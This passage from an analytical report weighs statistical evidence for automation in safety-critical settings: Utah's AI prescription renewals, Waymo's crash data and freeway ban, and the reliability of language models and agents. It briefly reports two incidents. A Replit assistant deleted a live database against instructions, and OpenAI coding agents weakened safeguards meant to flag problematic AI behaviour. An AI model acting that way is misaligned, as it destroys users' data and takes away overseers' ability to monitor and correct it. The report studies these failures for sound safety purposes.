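### What the reviewed cases can support

Suppose the first 250 patients make one request each and the system approves 180 of the requests (72%). If none of those approvals is dangerous, the failure-free test formula supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than about one approval in 60 is dangerous, or around 1,650 in every 100,000 renewals. By the end of phase 2, about 900 approvals, none of them dangerous, would support a claim of one in 300.

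The sampling in phase 3 could easily miss a problem of this size. If the system approved 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, it would approve ten dangerous renewals a month. A 5% sample would include none of the ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

These calculations also assume that the reviewing doctors recognise every dangerous renewal. The doctors rely on the information the system has gathered, so if it fails to ask about an important symptom, they may approve the system's mistake. The IDx-DR trial avoided this by giving its experts better images and hiding the system's answers. Doctronic's own doctors also did the early reviews, although the state has since begun an independent review.

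Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a metric but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI system renews some psychiatric drugs. Legion's doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% is well below that standard, and its 97% would also fail. A system that just met the 98% requirement, with four disagreements in 250, could still have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

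### Objections, records and liability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme in April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment because a patient's condition or other medicines may have changed. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This addressed the concern about immediate danger but left open what would happen once the doctors withdrew.

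The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety. It opposed autonomous renewal until independent studies had shown whether the system misses significant problems.

It might miss them partly because it may not see the patient's full medical record. The database of dispensed drugs does not contain blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most for chronic diseases, the programme's main focus, but recommends encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to. Its reasons are that doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs without full records, and that a strict rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults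 by one estimate.

Better access is the strongest argument for the programme, as it was for eye screening. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. However, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months after the launch, said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

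The state can reduce the danger by narrowing the list of drugs. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and by July the state had removed a drug of that kind and several others. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. The requirement for laboratory results is hard to reconcile with the original list, which, according to the memorandum, excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

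The contract preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and makes the company cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division. But Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's AI office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello said that courts had not settled who is liable in such cases. Digital Diagnostics, by contrast, accepts liability for its eye-screening system in its contracts.

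In August, Doctronic's programme was still in phase 1, so a doctor had to approve every renewal. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's experiment also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had joined.

### Changing a system after approval

Digital Diagnostics sought a new clearance from the FDA when it updated IDx-DR. For one early modification, it relied on a statement that the changes did not affect clinical performance, according to Innolitics, which publishes copies of FDA records. For a later version, cleared in June 2022, it ran the new software on images from the original trial. Innolitics' *K213037* reports a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, close to the original results.

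Reusing the same test images allows a direct comparison between versions of a system without recruiting more patients. But the test becomes less informative with each reuse, because developers who know where earlier versions failed can correct those errors without improving the system as much for new patients.

Since 2022, American law has also let manufacturers get future changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. This resembles the permitted ranges for constants at Darlington, except that a retrained network still needs testing after each change.

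Doctronic's contract anticipates regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes, but does not restart the count of reviewed patients after a change. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. At the early rates, 10,000 requests would lead to 2,800 referrals, of which doctors would consider about 870 unnecessary and 1,930 justified. If a new version eliminated the unnecessary referrals but also approved renewals in 5% of the cases where referral was justified, about 97 more patients would miss a review they needed.

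Doctronic could run each new version on cases that doctors had already reviewed, as Digital Diagnostics did with its trial images. But conversations are harder to reuse than images, because a new version may ask questions that the earlier patients never answered.

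## Driverless cars: strong crash statistics and the freeway ban of November 2026

Driverless cars have a far longer record than Utah's prescription programme, which by August 2026 had not yet got past its first 250 patients. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that by the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Yet on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

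### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the one for tests without a failure, with miles in place of tests. If λ is the human death rate per mile, the distance m needed for 95% confidence is given by

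e^(−λm) ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 20 / λ = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering it without a death. Estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

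Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but they have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Waymo's software does not appear to have caused either death, but a fair comparison has to count both, because the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault.

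If those were the only two fatal crashes by June, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, and the human rate lies well inside it. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 578 million miles to show that its rate was below 1.09. The national rate is a rough comparison for city taxis because it covers rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

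The company's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes between human drivers, so the simulation could not show whether the software might cause new kinds of crash.

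### Injury crashes and the human benchmark

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the miles driven so far support firmer conclusions about injuries. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because a federal estimate found that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

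| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death, against about 58 expected for human drivers. Despite the small count, the interval for that reduction is 85% to 99%.

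The benchmark is therefore a bigger source of doubt than the number of Waymo crashes. Human injury rates vary between the five cities by a factor of 3.4, and Waymo's by only 1.7. Waymo's cars had a slightly lower injury rate in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction looks much smaller in Phoenix because people there drive more safely. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole 82% reduction.

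A common mistake is to compare the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of human crashes. When two human drivers collide, estimates of total mileage include both drivers' miles, so researchers must count both vehicles. American police reported 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would understate the human rate by about 44%.

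Some Waymo cars drive without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were also rarer, by 82%, and airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. It also includes old cars and drunk drivers. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared 25 million Waymo miles with insurance claims for newer cars. Injury claims were 90% lower than for newer cars and 92% lower than for all cars.

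The reduction in injury crashes also varied by type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had seven with pedestrians, against 93 expected. It had 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% fewer than expected, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so other drivers may have caused many of them.

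Waymo's own staff did most of this work, but the company publishes the data so others can check it. An earlier version, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

Waymo's software has also changed repeatedly over those miles. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Pooling the versions may make the current software look worse than it is. In an example on its website, Waymo gives 34 crashes with an inflated airbag in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Its later total implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Better software may explain part of that fall, but the mix of cities and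 the counting methods may also have changed.

None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving.

### What happened on the freeways

Sataua reports that Waymo opened freeway routes to its California passengers in November 2025. Its cars had already driven themselves on freeways for years. The first failures in the company's account, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), came the following spring. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator that oversees recalls. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such incidents followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it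 had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

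The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures and help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Waymo gradually restored freeway trips for passengers from late July, around the time Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

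*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem occurred again, with Waymo's next recall documents listing eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

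The DMV's order took effect two days later and became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, although California's order did not apply there. Its taxis still use surface streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

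On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents but was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that problem on 6 November.

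To lift the ban, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable. As of 30 November, the only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

### Why the statistics and the ban can both be right

Waymo's statistics are averages for driving on surface streets, while the DMV was judging one kind of mistake on freeways. A fleet can have an excellent average even if it is dangerous on a small share of its miles. Suppose that 2% of a fleet's miles are on freeways, where it has serious crashes at ten times the human rate. If it matches Waymo's published rate on the other 98%, and the human rate is the same everywhere, its overall rate will still be about 75% below the human one.

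None of the 11 recent closed-lane incidents ended in a collision, but this is only weak evidence that the mistake is harmless. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, that chance could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. A collision at freeway speed with someone working on the road would probably be very serious.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on each of two days in November. A common-cause failure would produce this pattern. Waymo's cars run very similar software, so if one car misreads a closure, others that reach it may do the same. When a human driver makes a mistake, the next driver is not much more likely to repeat it.

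A full comparison would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Crash records do not show this, because most of these mistakes do not end in a crash. Waymo's cars may therefore have been no worse than people at avoiding construction zones. But the DMV had stronger evidence about whether Waymo had fixed a known problem. The company had identified causes, changed the software and put the cars back on freeways, and the cars then entered closed lanes again.

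Waymo's cars showed a similar weakness around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then moved off too early. The company updated its software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo deployed it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers another recall, of cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

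Each of these situations is a tiny part of all driving, so Waymo could fail in them repeatedly without much effect on its overall crash rate. Regulators can therefore reasonably restrict driving in the affected conditions and leave the rest of the service running. The restriction could still increase deaths if passengers switch to human drivers and those drivers are more dangerous on freeways, but Waymo had not published a freeway comparison showing that they are.

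### Carrying evidence over to new roads and new software

Some of what Waymo has shown on surface streets should also hold on freeways. The cars use the same sensors, for example, and must still detect other vehicles. But a freeway is a different operating domain. With a one-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 22 metres to stop from 25 mph and 99 metres from 65 mph, so it must recognise a closed lane from much farther away on a freeway. Stopping is also a less safe fallback there, because fast traffic may be coming up behind.

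*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this kind of problem. A simplified example, using the formula for failure-free tests from the NASA section, shows why the argument for carrying evidence over matters so much. Suppose assessors are virtually certain that a car is safe on surface streets, and want 95% confidence that it will have no more than one dangerous failure per million miles on freeways. If the surface-street performance carries over, they expect practically no failures, so their confidence before any freeway driving is the probability they assign to its carrying over.

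| Initial confidence that the performance carries over | Freeway miles needed without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.7 million |
| 95% | None |

The classical calculation ignores the surface-street record and requires 3 million miles of testing. A good argument for applying that record to freeways can therefore save much of this testing. But if the assessors start at 80% confidence, another 200 million miles on surface streets will not raise it, because their doubt is about how freeways differ from surface streets. Only evidence about that difference, such as tests at freeway construction sites, can reduce their doubt.

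A single dangerous failure on the freeway would leave the assessors with almost no support for the claim, because their favourable case assumed that such failures practically never happen. They would have to find and correct the cause, then justify a new starting point.

Waymo makes this kind of argument about its release process. It expects good results in existing cities to build confidence that the process will produce similar results in new areas. The freeway incidents weaken this argument, at least for new types of road, because Waymo released freeway software that failed in the spring and a corrected version that failed in the autumn.

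New software raises the same difficulty even if the roads don't change. Suppose each release has a 99% chance of being at least as safe as the one before. If the releases are independent, the chance that none of 12 releases makes the car less safe is about 89%. Assessors who want to rely on miles driven on earlier software must therefore justify every change made since. Restarting the count with each release would avoid this problem, but the software would often change before the cars had driven enough miles to provide evidence about rare crashes.

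To test a specific correction, engineers should count how often the cars encounter the situation it is meant to fix. To show that they make no more than one mistake in 1,000 closures, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake. Engineers can test many of these in simulation and on closed tracks, provided they include confusing layouts like those that misled the cars in May.

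The minimum test distances that regulators set can expose a poor system, but they are far too short to show that a good one is safer than human drivers. California's rules of April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company may deploy a light vehicle (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At the crash rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, an ordinary driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

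### Waymo's safety case and its remote staff

The company bases its release decisions on more than crash statistics. It tests each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it. A separate safety case explains why this process is adequate and gives evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After deployment, the company uses crash statistics to check both the release process and the safety case.

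This order is sensible, since nobody can collect millions of miles with a version of the software before releasing it. But it makes the acceptance criteria very important, and Waymo's public summary gives no numerical limits for them. One of its comparisons uses a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. That is a harder standard than the average driver, but it concerns avoiding collisions, so a car can meet it and still drive into a closed lane that is empty.

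The safety case also includes remote staff. When a car encounters an unusual situation, it can request information from them about its surroundings. Reimer considers the cars highly automated rather than autonomous because of these staff. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice and its driving autonomous by that standard.

At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so a remote worker who has to look at the scene and understand it could rarely correct the car in time to keep it out of a closed lane. The worker could still help it leave, as Waymo's June changes intended. The urgent decisions are therefore fully automated, much as on Paris metro line 14, where remote staff deal with problems after a train has stopped. Experiments on supervision also give little reason to expect a person to correct a nearly perfect system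 at short notice.

### How safe the law requires the cars to be

Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand. If one magnitude is a factor of ten, Waymo's record on surface streets meets that standard for serious injuries, which occur at about a nineteenth of the human rate, but not for injuries overall, which occur at between a sixth and a fifth of the human rate.

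Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

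A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had one fifth as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 82% reduction would make its cars only slightly safer than careful drivers. The true figure is hard to establish because traffic records do not show how many miles careful drivers drive.

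United Nations rules use a similar standard. Under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, these systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Whether a collision counts as preventable depends partly on whether a competent and careful driver could avoid it. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, whose draft a working party approved in January 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service.

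The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, so showing compliance through road testing alone would take about 750 million miles without a death.

The British test applies more directly to what happened in California, because a car that repeatedly drives into closed lanes may fail it without hitting anyone. But the Act gives no number for an "acceptably low" risk. Careful drivers also misread road closures occasionally, so regulators would still have to decide how often a driverless car may do so.

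## General-purpose AI models: high average scores and uneven consistency

The makers of a general-purpose AI model don't know what people will use it for, whereas the makers of a driverless car know that it will have to steer and brake on roads. Most general-purpose models are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, and often pictures, to respond to almost any request. Developers can also turn one into an agent, which works through a task in several steps using software tools, so that its inputs and possible actions are almost unlimited. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

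Before letting a general-purpose AI model make a safety-critical decision alone, assessors would need to know how often it fails in the situations where it will be used. Most published test scores are averages over one attempt at each question, so they don't show whether the model would succeed again on the same question or a very similar one.

### How Humanity's First Exam scores consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a starting question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

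The usual score is the share of correct answers. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Correct answers out of six | Usual score | Chance that four drawn at random are all correct |
|---|---|---|
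| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 or fewer | 50% or less | 0% |

A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right all six times and the fourth right five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its score for the family is 33%.

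| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

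These five leading models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solved every family at least once. This test is generous, since one correct answer out of 16 is enough to pass. In the table, each of the five models still failed 2% to 3% of individual questions on four tries in a row.

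The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had already answered incorrectly. The gap between people and models is also smaller than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried each starting question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them got right. People's individual answers to those questions were correct 91% of the time, so the leading models were more accurate than the average person on one try. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over repeats and variants.

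### Why pictures cause most of the errors

Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Objects that partly hid one another were a recurring problem. An AI model classified these errors, so the shares are approximate, but a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

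Many models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which helps much more with text than with pictures. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. Careful reasoning can expose an arithmetic mistake, but it helps much less if the model has misread the picture.

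People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Assessors therefore cannot judge a model's reliability on a task by how easy the task seems to them. This matters for any job that involves reading gauges, charts or camera images.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In an emergency, a model that made a similar mistake could recommend the textbook response to a fault that only resembles the textbook case.

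### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a model answered all 544 questions correctly, and that the questions were independent. The formula for tests without a failure gives the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁵⁴⁴ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.55%

Even a perfect score would therefore not rule out a failure rate of one in about 180 questions. The failure limit for Sizewell B's computerised protection system was more than five times stricter.

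The questions are also not quite independent, because a model that fails one question in a family is slightly more likely to fail the others. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20. After a standard adjustment, the 544 questions are equivalent to roughly 340 to 430 independent ones, which raises the limit to between 0.7% and 0.9%. Asking each question six times does not solve this, because it does not test the models on new questions.

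A larger difficulty is that assessors cannot match the test to the use of a model that accepts any request, because nobody can list what it will be asked or how often. They could match the test to one defined job, such as reading a particular set of instruments, but only for the settings they had tested. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

### Errors over many steps

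An agent can fail at any step of a task. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that it completes 20 steps without an error is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If errors are not independent, the chance of success could range from 80%, when no two errors ever occur in the same task, to 99%, when they always occur together. For the whole task to succeed 99.9% of the time, independent errors could occur in no more than about one step in 20,000. If a check catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the 82% chance of success rises to 98%.

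An early error can also spoil later work that depends on it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model in October. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If a task had 20 independent steps, a 46% success rate would correspond to about 96% per step.

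Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement could be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents. Every failure also counts equally in these figures, whether it wasted an hour or damaged something.

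### Measuring reliability apart from capability

Rabanser and colleagues try to separate how often an agent succeeds from how dependable it is. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
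- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results

One of their 12 measures shows why this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results are just as predictable, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

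Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant and customer service tasks. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Recent models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately. Consistency remained low, and many models still failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Results varied between runs even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers. They attribute this variation to causes such as rounding and server load.

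The customer-service set contained only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. The study also used only one agent design for each set, so a better design might have scored higher. The researchers sensibly keep safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the result.

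They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but not if its output takes effect immediately.

### Why asking again is not an independent check

A simple way to catch errors would be to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This catches random slips but not errors caused by the question itself. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in the exam had been independent across attempts, it would have failed all four attempts on about one in four million questions. It actually failed all four on about 2% of questions, so four attempts were hardly better than one for this model.

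Different models are a better check, but they also share errors, much as separately written programs do. In one family of spatial questions in the exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this with a hidden score for each model on each question:

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ

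All the models share U, which reflects how misleading the question is, and each model has its own ξ. A model gives a wrong answer when its Z falls below a threshold, and ρ is the correlation between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of questions. If ρ is zero, both are wrong on 0.01%. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on about 0.13%, or 13 times as many.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it.

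Buying models from different developers may reduce the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, which suggests that independent checks could become harder to find as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), however, tested small models on estimates of unknown quantities and found that errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than between families. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

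### Language models in control rooms

Proposals for nuclear plants give language models much less authority than the automatic protection systems that already shut reactors down. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an agent that would help operators follow procedures in a digital control room. The agent may recommend actions, subject to safety limits and a running estimate of the operators' mental state, but the operators decide. The paper's reasons are the randomness of language models and the nuclear industry's principle of having several independent layers of protection.

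A second design gives the model a more direct role in controlling the plant. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a small language model proposes numerical control settings for a reactor, and a simulator screens them. Large errors became much rarer as the number of simulated training scenarios rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This result applies only to situations like those in the training data, and the screening depends on the simulator's accuracy. On an experimental rig for small reactors, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answers operators' questions and runs calculations, such as power consumption from voltage and current.

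Outside nuclear power, *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray research centre in California, has deployed an accelerator control system driven by a language model. An accelerator has a safe state because operators can switch off its beam.

A model that only advises or proposes could fit the existing division between control and protection, in which owners claim little reliability for control systems. But bad proposals could make the plant less safe by causing more emergencies. If the model's mistakes meant that the plant needed its protection system ten times a year instead of once, unprotected events would be ten times as frequent with the same protection system.

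### The case for letting a model act

The argument for giving a general-purpose model more authority is strongest when something simpler can check its output. A proof-checking program can confirm a formal mathematical proof even if the model that wrote it is unreliable, and OpenAI's October release included formal versions of many proofs. Few safety-critical decisions can be checked so completely. Engineers can test a program that a model wrote, but the tests may miss the same cases that the model did.

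Reversible actions also need less evidence. A model that drafts a maintenance plan leaves time for someone to correct it, whereas one that opens a valve may not. Designers can restrict the model to a short list of permitted actions, as Utah did when it barred its prescription-renewal system from changing doses. A simple program, like the monitors proposed for neural networks in aircraft, can enforce the list. The model must not be able to alter that program. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

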